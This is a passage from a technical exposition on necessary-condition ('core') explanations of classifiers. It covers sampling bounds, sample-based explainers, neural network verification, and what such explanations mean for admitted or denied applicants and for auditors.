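At least two of these four literals must be false members. The sample has nobody with both a vacation and a meeting. If the classifier predicts a hike for such a person, "no meeting" is not core to "hike". If it predicts no hike, "no vacation" is not core to "no hike". Similarly, its prediction for a person with neither a vacation nor a meeting rules out either "vacation" as core to "hike" or "meeting" as core to "no hike". The seven rows do not show which of the four are false.

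Adding an instance to a sample may leave the sample core unchanged or empty it. Amgoud adds an eighth person, who is on vacation, has a concert and nothing else, and goes hiking, and the sample core of "hike" stays the same. *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, 2023) gives an example in which three of seven instances belong to one class and share two literals. An eighth instance of that class has neither literal, so adding it empties the sample core.

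### How many draws are enough

If we draw instances at random, we can bound how wrong the sample core is likely to be. Suppose we draw m instances independently from the class, each with n features. We want to bound the probability that some literal appears in all m instances even though more than a fraction ε of the class lacks it.

1. The first draw has n literals, so there are at most n candidates.
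2. If more than a share ε of the class lacks a candidate, each later draw contains it with probability below 1 − ε.
3. The other m − 1 draws are independent, so such a candidate survives them all with probability below (1 − ε)^(m−1).
4. There are at most n such candidates, so the chance that at least one of them survives is at most n(1 − ε)^(m−1).

An image of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784. With ε = 0.01, about 970 draws are enough to bring the bound on the chance of failure below 5%. We can then be 95% confident that every literal in the sample core holds for at least 99% of the class.

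The next table gives the number of draws for other cases, always with a 5% chance of failure.

| Features | Each literal missing from at most 1% of the class | Each literal missing from at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 638 | 6,395 |
| 784 | 963 | 9,657 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,674 | 16,804 |

The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and it does not depend on the size of the class or the number of values per feature. Greater precision requires many more draws, about ten times as many for a share ten times smaller.

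The method is old in learning theory. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Leslie Valiant studied which rules a program can learn from examples. To learn a rule that joins literals with "and", the program can start with all literals and delete each one that a positive example contradicts. The remaining literals are the sample core. In Valiant's setting, the class follows a rule of this form, as the beach does with "hot". The bound above holds without this assumption, but the remaining literals may then predict the class badly, though they still describe what its members share.

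The bound also applies to each literal separately. If a class consists of 100 equal groups, and each group lacks a different one of 100 literals, then every literal appears in 99% of the class but no member has all 100.

A weaker bound holds for the whole set. Among m + 1 draws, with m at least 2, at most one draw per feature can lack a literal that all the others share, so at most n draws lack one. Each draw is equally likely to come last, so after m draws, the chance that the next member of the class lacks some literal in the sample core is at most n/(m + 1). With 784 features, it takes about 78,400 draws to bring this below 1%.

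### Exceptions that sampling misses

Neither bound makes it certain that a literal belongs to the core. For example, the classifier in the earlier hardness proof returns 1 when "Φ or f" is true. If Φ has 30 variables and exactly one solution, class 1 contains 1,073,741,824 instances with f=1 and one instance with f=0. The core is empty because of that one instance, since f=1 is the only literal that all the others share.

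A sample of 970 draws has less than one chance in a million of including the input that lacks f=1. An even chance would require about 744 million draws. The sample core will therefore almost certainly be {f=1}. The sampling bound is still correct, because only about a billionth of the class lacks f=1.

Choosing inputs cleverly instead of randomly does not help anyone who sees only labels. Each run with f=0 rules out just one combination of the 30 variables, so finding the right one among the billion combinations takes about half a billion runs on average. Shortening the search requires knowledge of the classifier, such as a formula to give a solver, a guarantee that the model is monotone, or a proved bound on its output.

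The classes with the largest cores give us the most to explain, but they are also the hardest to find by random sampling. A class with 20 yes/no core literals fills at most 1/1,048,576 of the feature space. If we draw inputs uniformly from the whole space and keep those with the right label, collecting 970 members takes more than a billion runs of the classifier on average.

Another method is to start from an input known to have the label, such as the one that needs explaining, and change its features one at a time. Each changed copy that keeps the label rules out the literal that was changed. In the college example, drawing three admitted applicants at random and changing each of their features in turn wrongly leaves a literal in the core in fewer than 1% of cases. Without the changes, even eight draws produce this error in at least 1% of cases.

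A search that changes one feature at a time and moves only through "yes" instances can also miss part of the class. If a classifier returns "yes" when exactly one of two features is on, changing either feature of (1, 0) gives "no". A search starting there never reaches (0, 1), so it returns two core literals for a class that has none. The sampling bound does not apply to inputs found by such a search, because they are not independent draws.

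### Allowing a few exceptions

If a sample can only show that nearly all members have a literal, one could ask for no more than that. The relaxed core of a class consists of the literals that at least a share 1 − ε of its members have. With ε = 0 it is the ordinary core. When the sampling bound holds,

Core(c) ⊆ Core_D(c) ⊆ relaxed core of c.

The relaxed core can contain features even when the core is empty. Eight of the nine denied applicants failed the exam, so E=0 is in the relaxed core of Deny for any ε of at least 1/9. For "Φ or f", where Φ has a single solution, the relaxed core is {f=1} even when ε is one in a million, which describes the class far better than an empty set does.

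Researchers have also relaxed sufficient reasons, but for the opposite purpose. Sufficient reasons are often too long to read, and a reason that makes the class highly probable rather than certain can be shorter. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, write that computing such explanations exactly is usually unrealistic, and propose faster approximations. The relaxed core is easier to estimate because we can judge each literal separately by counting the sampled members that have it.

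The price is that a literal in the relaxed core is no longer a condition for the label: the ninth denied applicant lacks E=0.

A set of relaxed literals can also have more exceptions than any one of its members. A set of core literals is necessary whenever each of its members is, but if each of ten relaxed literals is missing from 1% of the class, up to 10% of the class may lack at least one.

When the shares come from real cases, the relaxed core can also include features that the classifier ignores. Suppose 99% of all applicants to a college live in the country, and the classifier ignores where they live. About 99% of the admitted and about 99% of the denied will then be residents, so with ε = 0.02 residence joins the relaxed core of both classes, even though it never makes a difference to the label, as a true core literal always does. This problem cannot arise if the features are yes/no,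 all instances count equally and ε is below one half, because a feature that the classifier ignores then splits every class in half.

### Explainers built from data

The published theorems about explaining from data concern sufficient reasons. Amgoud and Ben-Naim define an explainer that works from any set of instances with at least one from each class. It returns the minimal sets of literals that guarantee a class among those instances. They prove that it satisfies Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Irreducibility. It can violate their other six axioms: Coreness, Completeness, Exhaustivity, Representativity, Coherence and Relevance.

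Two samples of two applicants each are enough to show all six failures.

| Sample | Admitted | Denied | Explanations of Admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | E=1, F=1, W=0, G=1 | E=1, F=1, W=0, G=0 | {G=1} |
| B | E=1, F=1, W=1, G=0 | E=0, F=0, W=0, G=0 | {E=1}, {F=1}, {W=1} |

In sample A, both applicants passed the exam, so the exam does not distinguish them. The only explanation is good grades, which are not core, so Coreness is violated. The explanation omits the exam, which is core, and this violates Completeness. It also omits work experience and an earlier application, which are relevant, and this violates Exhaustivity. Greg was admitted with poor grades, so no explanation applies to him, and this violates Representativity.

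In sample B, being a first-time applicant ({F=1}) counts as a reason for admission, although it never helps anyone (Relevance). Failing the exam ({E=0}) counts as a reason for denial, so a first-time applicant who failed the exam has a reason for each decision (Coherence).

A sample core would keep the exam in both cases, because every admitted applicant has passed it. It may include extra literals, which violates Coreness, and an unseen member of the class may lack one of them, which violates Representativity. But it never omits a literal that belongs to the core, so it always satisfies Completeness. New data can only shorten a sample core, whereas the same data can both destroy minimal sufficient reasons and create new ones.

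Amgoud and colleagues (2024) prove that no sample-based explainer can satisfy Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility together. Their proof uses three instances with two yes/no features: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), each in its own class. The only minimal reason for the first instance's class is {f2=1}, and the only one for the second's is {f1=1}. The unseen instance (1, 1) contains both reasons but can have only one class.

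*Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions* (2021) attributes incorrect explanations from Anchors and LIME to such clashes. Both are popular programs that explain a prediction from a sample of inputs. In experiments on several datasets, Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier found that minimal reasons generated from data were "generally incorrect".

Amgoud and colleagues would rather give up minimality than let explanations clash, which can make explanations much longer. The zoo data cover 101 animals in seven classes, each described by 16 features. If an explanation must not clash with any other reason that the data support, {milk} is no longer enough to explain why an antelope is a mammal. A minimal explanation then has 14 literals, including four legs, a tail and not being venomous.

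They also tried a surrogate, a simpler model that agrees with the classifier on all the data. Their surrogate was a decision tree that classifies all 101 animals correctly, and they explained the tree over its whole feature space. The antelope's explanation is again {milk}, and the crow's becomes {no milk, feathers}, so the two explanations no longer conflict.

The same tree shows how a surrogate affects the core. Every mammal in the data gives milk and none has feathers, so the sample core of "mammal" contains both "milk" and "no feathers". The tree tests milk first and labels every animal that gives milk a mammal, even if it has feathers, so its core for "mammal" is {milk}. A tree that tested feathers first could fit the same 101 animals and have both literals in its core. Amgoud and colleagues describe the choice of surrogate as essentially arbitrary, so a surrogate's core is not evidence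 of how the original classifier labels animals outside the data.

The advantage of data-based explanations is that they are quick to compute. Checking whether a set of literals is sufficient within a sample takes time proportional to the number of instances times the number of features, however complex the classifier is. Computing the sample core takes one pass over the data, which for the zoo means 1,616 entries. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents sample-based explanations as a rigorous and scalable alternative to reasoning about the model itself. They are rigorous as statements about the sample. For example, we can be certain from a set of admission files that every admitted applicant in it passed the exam, but not that no one can get in without passing.

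### Impossible inputs

Some instances are missing from every sample because they cannot occur. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2023) study constraints such as "only women can be pregnant", which rules out any instance that combines "pregnant" with "male". They point out that explaining from a sample amounts to imposing an artificial constraint that only the inputs in the sample exist. In both cases, leaving out instances can enlarge the core but cannot shrink it.

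Suppose a clinic's classifier sends a leaflet to everyone whose file is marked "pregnant" and ignores the patient's sex. Over the whole feature space, the core of "send" is {pregnant}. If we leave out pregnant men, everyone who gets the leaflet is female, so the core becomes {pregnant, female}, which includes a literal that the classifier never uses.

The same thing happens with sufficient reasons. Under this constraint, {male} guarantees that a patient gets no leaflet. Cooper and Amgoud call such an explanation superfluous, because it is logically correct only under the constraint. They remedy this by comparing how many realistic instances each explanation covers. "Not pregnant" covers some of the women as well as all the men covered by "male", so they drop "male".

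For necessary conditions, we have to make the opposite comparison, because a necessary condition is more informative when fewer instances satisfy it. "Pregnant" implies "female", so we can drop "female" from the core. This comparison does not always identify the literal that the classifier uses. If two literals always occur together in realistic inputs, they cover the same instances, so we cannot use coverage to choose between them.

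It also doesn't help when the added literal is the whole core. Suppose the clinic sends the leaflet to patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. The core over the whole feature space is empty, because some recipients are only pregnant and others only breastfeeding. If men can't be recorded in the files as having either condition, the realistic core is {female}, and there is no other core literal to imply it.

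Constraints can affect sufficient reasons far more than they affect the core. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier uses only its last feature, but a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when enough of the others are 1. With 31 features, any 15 of the first 30 are enough. An instance whose features are all 1 then has 155,117,520 superfluous minimal reasons besides the real one. The core of its class is still just the last feature, because no other literal belongs to every realistic member.

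An exact search can also handle constraints. We add them to the class formula so that the solver looks only for realistic instances, and it still needs at most n + 1 calls. By contrast, Cooper and Amgoud prove that checking one of their coverage-based sufficient reasons belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe are harder than those a SAT solver handles. With constraints, the quick methods for simple models may fail. In a monotone model, the most favourable instance may be impossible, and changing its features then no longer gives the core of the realistic inputs.

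If no realistic instance receives a label, every literal is core to that label, because the class has no realistic member that lacks the literal. Any claim about a realistic core therefore requires at least one realistic member of the class.

### Which inputs should count

The main argument for counting every input is that lists of impossible inputs are often wrong. A clerk can enter the wrong sex, and the clinic's classifier will still send the leaflet to a "pregnant male". If the file records legal sex, the entry may be correct, because some transgender men become pregnant. Cooper and Amgoud mention the platypus, which produces milk and lays eggs. Someone who had seen only mice and eagles might have ruled that combination out, and would then have included "lays no eggs" in the core of "mammal". A literal in the full core holds for every input with that label, including inputs nobody expected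 and inputs made up to deceive the classifier.

Conversely, an exception that never occurs can remove a useful explanation. Suppose a bank's classifier approves loans only for people with an income, but would also approve a retired three-year-old without one. "Has an income" is then not core to "approve", even though every real applicant without an income is refused. Amgoud and Cooper note that other researchers require counterfactual explanations to be plausible, meaning that changed values should resemble those in the training data. The core has no such requirement, so unrealistic inputs count as much as ordinary ones.

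The choice of which inputs to count also arises with explainers that alter an input and observe the new label. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues discuss a proposal to let the user state which constraints the inputs must satisfy. This at least makes the assumption explicit, and it would be sensible to do the same for a core.

Whether to use the full core or the realistic core depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether the clinic's classifier uses sex needs the full core or a direct test, since the realistic core would wrongly suggest that it does. The realistic core is more useful for finding out who actually gets the leaflet, because it shows that no man does, which the full core would not show. For a promise such as "without this you cannot be admitted", the full core is safer, because the promise must also hold for applicants nobody has thought of.

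When only a sample or realistic core is available, unrealistic inputs are still useful as tests. For example, we can change "female" to "male" in a pregnant woman's file and run the classifier once. If it still sends the leaflet, being female is not one of its requirements. If it doesn't, "female" is necessary for that patient, but the classifier may still send the leaflet for some other file that lacks "female", whether or not that file is realistic.

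## Neural networks, images and continuous features

The features so far have mostly had two or three values. A pixel in a greyscale image usually has one of 256 brightness levels, and an exam score or an income can lie anywhere in a range. A literal still gives one exact value, such as "pixel 300 has brightness 117", so when every feature has this many possible values, the members of a class rarely all share a literal.

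### Why exact values are hardly ever core

Amgoud and Cooper define the core only for features with finitely many values. The definition also makes sense for continuous features, but the core is then almost always empty. A neural network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. In most networks the scores change continuously with the input, so if one class scores strictly higher than the others for an input, it also does so for all inputs close enough to that one. The class therefore contains a small ball of inputs in which every feature varies, so no feature has the same value for all inputs in the class.

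The core of a class can also be empty for digital images, and two runs of the network are enough to show it. We run the network on an image, shift the brightness of every pixel by one level, and run it again. The two images share no literal, so if they get the same label, the core of that class is empty.

Engineers train networks to ignore such changes, and verification programs can prove that they do. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. For 6,604 of the 10,000 test photographs, the network gives the right label and provably keeps it when every colour value changes by up to two levels out of 255. The test set has 1,000 photographs per class, so these 6,604 must come from at least seven classes, and at least seven of the ten cores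 are therefore empty.

A network with a core pixel would behave strangely. If brightness 117 at pixel 300 were core to the label "7", changing it to 118 would change the label of every image the network classifies as a 7.

The earlier limits on cores support the same conclusion. For images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels of 256 levels each and only ten classes, at least one core must be empty. If each of the other nine classes had a core literal, each would fill at most 1/256 of the feature space, and the network would give the tenth label to more than 96% of all possible images.

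Yes/no features in the same classifier can still have core values, and features of any kind can be locally necessary. Bassan and colleagues note that many of their complexity results on local and global explanations also apply to real-valued inputs.

### Coarser values

One way to handle continuous features is to divide each feature into ranges and treat each range as a value. Suppose a college admits applicants when 2s + g is at least 200, where s is the exam score and g is the grade average, each from 0 to 100. An applicant with perfect grades needs an exam score of at least 50, and anyone with lower grades needs a higher score. Every admitted applicant therefore scores between 50 and 100, so if that range is treated as one value, it is core to "admit", even though no exact score is.

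| Ranges for the exam score | Core of "admit" |
|---|---|
| under 40; 40 or more | {40 or more} |
| under 50; 50 or more | {50 or more} |
| under 60; 60 or more | ∅ |
| under 50; 50 to under 75; 75 or more | ∅ |

The first row is correct but weaker than it could be. In the third row, an applicant with an exam score of 55 and a grade average of 95 gets in, so a score of 60 or more is not necessary. The last row includes the best cut, at 50, but the extra cut at 75 splits the admitted applicants between two ranges. Someone who chooses the cuts without knowing the classifier can easily miss the requirement.

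Ranges also discard information that the classifier uses. With a single cut at 50 for both features, applicants with (60, 90) and (60, 60) have the same coarse description, but the college admits only the first. No combination of these ranges guarantees admission, so the coarse description supports a necessary reason for "admit" but no sufficient one.

We could treat each pixel of an image as either dark or light. One core literal would then limit a class to half of the feature space instead of 1/256 of it. But switching a core pixel would still have to change the label of every image in the class. If even one image keeps its label no matter which single pixel we switch, the core is empty. Checking this for an image takes 784 runs of the classifier, one for each pixel.

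### Intervals

Intervals avoid the choice of cuts. For each feature j and class c, we find the lowest and highest values that occur in the class:

low_j(c) = the minimum of x_j over all instances x with class c,

high_j(c) = the maximum of x_j over the same instances.

Together these intervals form the smallest box that contains the class, which we can call its interval core. An instance outside even one of these intervals cannot receive the label, so each interval is necessary on its own, as each core literal is. For a yes/no feature written as 0 or 1, the interval is the single value 1 exactly when that value is core, so the interval core includes the ordinary core as a special case.

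We find the lowest exam score that allows "admit" by giving the applicant the best possible grades, g = 100, and solving 2s + 100 = 200. The exam interval is therefore [50, 100]. The grades interval is [0, 100], because an applicant with a perfect exam score is admitted whatever their grades. This box covers half of the possible applicants, but the college admits only a quarter. For example, an applicant with an exam score of 60 and grades of 10 is inside the box but is not admitted.

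An interval also covers any gap within a class. If a classifier labels a body temperature "abnormal" below 36 °C or above 38 °C, the interval for "abnormal" is the whole scale, although 37 °C never gets that label. The interval for "normal" is exactly 36 to 38 °C. As with exact values, a single unusual member can stretch an interval across the whole range.

With images, nearly every pixel's interval is likely to be the full range from 0 to 255, which is uninformative. To test one pixel, we take an image from the class and set the pixel first to 0 and then to 255. If the label stays the same both times, the pixel's interval is the full range. Testing all 784 pixels this way takes 1,568 runs of the classifier.

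A large class cannot have many short intervals. If a class fills a tenth of the feature space, at most three of its intervals can cover half the range or less. A box whose 784 intervals each cover 99% of the range fills less than 0.04% of the space.

### Putting the question to a verifier

For neural networks, a verifier can replace the SAT solver. Given a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the scores, the verifier searches the region for an input that meets the condition. It returns such an input, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

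We can use a verifier to check whether a label can occur without a certain value. We give it the region of all inputs that lack the value, with every other feature free, and the condition that the label's score is at least as high as every other score. If the verifier proves that no input in the region meets this condition, the value is core. For an interval, we ask whether the label can occur when the feature is below a threshold, and adjust the threshold by binary search. Finding one end of an interval among 256 levels takes at most eight questions, so finding both ends for 784 pixels takes at most 12,544.

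The leading verifiers combine two techniques, bounding and splitting:

1. Compute limits on the value of each unit in the network, layer by layer, for all inputs in the region.
2. If these limits show that the label's score always stays below some other score, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, look for an actual input with the label.
4. If the search finds none, split the region in two and repeat the steps for each part.

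The limits are loose because the verifier approximates what some units do. A typical unit adds up its inputs to get a number z, and outputs z if it is positive and 0 if not. Suppose z can lie between −1 and 3. The verifier replaces the unit's bent graph with the triangle between that graph and the straight line joining its two ends. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. These errors build up from layer to layer, and a wider region has more units whose z can be either positive or negative. Splitting the region by the sign of one unit's z removes the error for that unit.

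Verifiers normally let every feature vary continuously, so a yes/no feature can take the value 0.5. A proof is still valid, because it also covers 0 and 1. But an input with a value of 0.5 for such a feature is not an instance, so it does not show that a literal is missing from the core. One of the competition's benchmarks handles this by adding units that detect any input other than 0 or 1. Its networks represent logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and the verifier has to find out whether each formula has a solution. Four tools answered all 100 cases correctly. The core of the earlier classifier "Φ or f" depended on the same question.

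### Computing a region that contains the class

A different approach is to compute an outer approximation, a region that provably contains the whole class. The set of inputs that lead to a given output is called the output's preimage. *PREMAP* (2024) distinguishes preimage approximation, which describes this set, from ordinary verification, which answers a yes/no question about a region.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, an early method of this kind. INVPROP bounds the minimum of any weighted sum of the features over all inputs whose scores meet given linear conditions. Requiring a label to have the highest score gives one such condition for each rival class. If one feature has weight 1 and the others weight 0, the minimum is the lower end of that feature's interval.

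Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so INVPROP computes a lower bound on it. If this bound is too low, the box is larger than necessary, but it still contains the class. Other weights give slanted boundaries, which can fit more closely. In the college example, the weights 2 and 1 give the condition 2s + g ≥ 200, which describes the class exactly. With hundreds of features, though, a weighted sum is much harder to read than an interval.

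Earlier bounding methods computed the limits on each unit from the input region alone. When that region is the entire feature space, these limits are almost useless. INVPROP also uses the condition on the output, and repeatedly tightens the limits in all layers.

Kotha and colleagues tried this on a small classifier with two ordinary labels and a third output for unfamiliar inputs. They approximated the set of inputs to which the classifier assigns an ordinary label.

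| Method | Size compared with the true set | Time |
|---|---|---|
| exact optimisation | 1.47 times | 1,562 seconds |
| INVPROP | 4.39 times | 3.8 seconds |
| INVPROP, with the input space split into four | 1.14 times | 12 seconds |

Exact optimisation still gives too large a region because the true set has dents, which an intersection of straight boundaries cannot reproduce. Using four separate pieces gives a closer fit, but no longer gives one simple interval per feature. A control problem with six inputs took 214 seconds. The paper's largest network has 167,000 units, but it was used to check small changes to given images, not to describe a class.

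Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, also compute inner approximations, in which every input provably has the label. They note that splitting the ranges of input features works badly for images, so they split on the network's units instead. Their program, PREMAP2, can handle image networks when only a patch of the image varies. It was at least ten times as fast as its predecessor on control tasks and finished three times as many of the harder patch problems within the time limit. A result about a patch holds only while the rest of the image stays fixed, so it is a local condition and does not show that anything is core.

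### Bracketing the core from both sides

An outer approximation and a sample together give limits on a core that neither can give alone. Let O be a region that provably contains class c, and D a set of inputs that includes some members of c. Then

the literals shared by all of O ⊆ Core(c) ⊆ Core_D(c).

A literal is certainly core if every member of O has it, and certainly not core if any sampled member lacks it. All other literals remain undecided. The true interval is similarly bounded, since it lies inside the interval for O and contains all the values in the sampled members.

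Suppose a verifier proves that the college admits nobody with an exam score below 45, and the lowest score among the admitted applicants we have seen is 60. We then know that a score of at least 45 is necessary for admission and that a score of at least 61 is not, but we don't know whether a score of at least 55 is. We can lower the upper end of this gap by taking the applicant with 60, raising the grades to 100 and lowering the exam score until the decision changes, which happens just below 50. To raise the lower end, we can have the verifier split the range between 45 and 50 into smaller parts.

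Unlike the earlier sampling bound, this bracket involves no probability, and the sampled inputs can come from anywhere. We can also stop early, since every necessary condition already proved stays valid.

With images, the sample usually determines most of the result. The verifier has nothing left to prove once changed copies of a few images have shown that every interval is the full range.

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

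The 2026 competition, held in July, had 3,373 questions in its main track. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The table gives its results on five of the benchmarks.

| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Region | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| classifying photographs (VGG16) | 150,528 | 138 million | changes to a photograph, from one pixel to all | 18 of 18 |
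| classifying photographs (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | small changes to a photograph | 177 of 200 |
| aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | parts of the input range | 186 of 186 |
| randomly generated networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | a fixed square | 32 of 32 |
| safety of control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | the entire range of states | 12 of 12 |

Many of the collision-avoidance proofs took around two seconds. The TinyImageNet proofs took between about one second and one minute, with a limit of 100 seconds.

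The network sizes make these results look more encouraging for cores than they are. Checking a core means letting all the other features vary freely, but Ladner and colleagues note that most benchmarks cover only small regions around known inputs or part of the input range. The control benchmark covers the whole input range, but its networks are tiny. The results on randomly generated networks suggest that many parameters need not be an obstacle when there are only two inputs.

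Even small regions can be too hard to verify. In a separate test on six image networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions about small input changes unanswered, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. For one network, it left 14% unanswered.

Verifiers also make mistakes. For cores, a false proof is worse than a false counterexample, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, while a false proof would add a condition to the core that is not necessary. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or left out a required counterexample. On 200 questions about transformer networks for images, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so the scoring could not show whether the additional proofs were right. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that can be checked independently.

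None of the benchmarks, as described, requires finding the core of a class, and the contributions Amgoud and Cooper list are theoretical. The evidence therefore does not show how large a network can be before proving a non-empty core becomes impractical. Such a proof looks feasible for a small network with a handful of inputs. For image networks, the core is usually empty, which is easy to show at any network size.

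### Concepts in place of pixels

People usually describe a picture by concepts such as stripes, wheels or a closed loop, rather than by the brightness of its pixels. A third repair uses these concepts as features, with a detector that checks whether each one is present. This replaces hundreds of pixels with a few yes/no features, and "stripes" might be a core feature of the label "zebra".

If the classifier first detects concepts and then decides only from them, we can compute the core of the second step with the methods for yes/no features. If it works directly on pixels, we have to ask whether any image gets the label "zebra" while the detector finds no stripes. That question involves two networks, the classifier and the detector, with the same input. Ladner and colleagues report that the latest version of the competition's standard format can express questions about several networks at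 once.

The explanation is only as good as the concept detector. If the detector finds stripes in almost every image, "stripes" may be in the core of "zebra", but it gives almost no information about zebras. If the detector misses faint stripes, "stripes" can drop out of the core even though the classifier requires them. Also, most possible images look like noise, and one noisy image labelled "zebra" with no detected stripes is enough to remove "stripes" from the core. To keep it, we may have to consider only realistic images.

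A generator, a network that produces realistic images from a few numbers, offers a way to do this. One competition benchmark uses a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. It places a generator in front of the controller and treats the two as a single network. This network has four inputs, which are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that control the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions in the benchmark. The questions compared the controller with a simpler formula and did not concern explanations, but the same arrangement could show whether a steering decision requires the aircraft to be on one side of the line.

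A small set of inputs helps with explanation only if people can understand what the inputs mean. Another benchmark involves classifying sentences from 30 numbers that a language model computes for each sentence. An interval for the seventeenth number could be a correct necessary condition for a label, but nobody could tell what it meant. The taxiway inputs are understandable, but any proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a runway in fog, the proof does not cover the controller's behavior in that case.

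## What a core explanation tells a person

Even when people understand every feature, the value of a core explanation depends on who reads it. An admitted applicant may want to know what the decision depended on. A denied applicant wants to know how to get in next time, and an auditor wants to know whether the college's program excludes anyone.

### The admitted applicant

Susan and Greg can receive the same letter: "You would not have got in without passing the exam." The sentence is true of all seven admitted applicants, so any two who compare letters will find no difference. The letter also reveals nothing private, because anyone who knows the core of Admit and hears that Susan got in can already tell that she passed.

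But the letter leaves out what was particular to Susan. She would have been denied with poor grades, so she has a reason to keep hers up if the college checks final grades before term starts. She would learn this only from an explanation specific to her decision. The letter may also mislead a friend who takes it to mean that passing the exam is enough.

### The denied applicant

The core of Deny is empty, so the college can send a denied applicant the core of Admit instead: "Nobody gets in without passing the exam." Seven of the eight applicants who failed the exam would get in if they passed it and changed nothing else. The eighth would still be denied, and the denied applicant who has already passed learns nothing from the letter.

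Such a letter can also expose mistakes, since an applicant who did pass will see that the file is wrong. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) lists three purposes of the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse: to expose mistakes, to reveal discrimination, and to support recourse, meaning a person's ability to get a better decision by changing their own features.

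For recourse, a denied applicant must gain every literal they lack from the core of the favourable class. If they lack exactly one, changing any other single feature will not reverse the denial. If they lack two or more, no single change is enough. At the college with interviews, the core of "admit" is {E=1, G=1}, so someone who failed the exam and has poor grades must change both.

The explanations lenders commonly use come with no such guarantee. They list the features with the highest scores from programs such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public lending datasets and worked out what each denied person could change. They ruled out only changes impossible for everyone, such as getting younger. The table gives their results for logistic regression, a kind of linear model.

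| Dataset | People in the dataset | Denied people who can get approved by changing one feature | Who must change two or more | Who cannot get approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 5,842 | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| german | 1,000 | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| givemecredit | 120,268 | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |

On heloc, at most 41.0% of the people who were denied could have received a list with a feature that would help on its own. SHAP's top four features included such a feature for 22.7% of all those denied, and LIME's did for 7.3%. SHAP therefore missed nearly half of the people such a list could have helped, and LIME missed more than four in five. Restricting SHAP to features that people can change raised its share only to 29.7%.

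Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each feature by the share of possible changes to it that lead to approval. They list only features that can lead to approval when changed alone, so 59% of denied applicants in the HELOC dataset get no list. They suggest warning people who need to change several features at once, and alerting developers or regulators about people who cannot get approved at all.

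A list of features can also mislead because it leaves out the values. For one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100, changing income alone would lead to approval only if it fell by at least 581. A core literal avoids this problem because it includes the required value, but an interval can still mislead by including values that would not lead to approval. Another applicant, who was using 99% of the available credit, would be approved at 66% but not at 55%, and any interval that covers all the approved values also covers 55%.

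### Denials that no permitted change can alter

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, developed a way to prove that a person has no recourse. They list every version of a person's file that permitted changes could produce, and run the model on all of them. If the model denies every version, no permitted change can reverse the denial. The permitted changes preserve links between features, so a longer account history, for example, also makes the person older.

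The share of fixed denials varied widely between models. On givemecredit it was 16.5% for boosted trees and 0.2% for a random forest, another way of combining decision trees. On heloc the two were about equally accurate, but the share was 22.3% for the boosted trees and 31.3% for the random forest. Cheon and colleagues also trained boosted trees on heloc, and 53.1% of those denials were fixed. Each figure therefore describes one trained model and is weak evidence about the dataset or the type of model. It is also a minimum, because real people face limits beyond those that apply to everybody.

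Kothari and colleagues also tested two programs that suggest what people who were denied should change. Between 2.2% and 57.7% of these people received a suggestion that was impossible to carry out, depending on the program, dataset and model. The programs could handle limits on single features but not links between features.

The core doesn't show which changes are possible, but it can still show that some denials are fixed, because a person who can never acquire one of the core literals of "approve" will always be denied. Cheon and colleagues give a small example in which the most accurate model approves only people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000. Both literals are core to "approve", so the core shows that everyone aged 60 or over is denied. The example's data include 70 such people, 20 of whom repaid their loans.

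In a similar example from Kothari and colleagues, the most accurate model denies only people who are at least 60 and have applied before. The people it approves share no literal, so the core of "approve" is empty and gives them no information. The core of "deny" contains both literals. Changing either one would lead to approval, but nobody can become younger or undo an earlier application. As a result, 42 people in the data have a denial they cannot change, including 15 who repaid.

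### The auditor

If an auditor finds a protected attribute, such as a particular sex or age group, in the core of a favourable class, that proves that nobody without it can ever receive the label. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real case in which a model for allocating livers in the United Kingdom excluded all young patients, no matter how ill they were. Such an exclusion is not necessarily wrong, since a maternity benefit may exclude men on purpose.

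An empty core, by contrast, does not show that a classifier is fair. The lender that turned Alice down has stricter requirements for women than for men, but sex is in neither of its cores. Even if a lender accepted millions of possible male applicants and just one possible woman, "male" would not be core. If a classifier has no feature for sex, sex cannot appear in any core, although a feature such as occupation may partly stand in for it.

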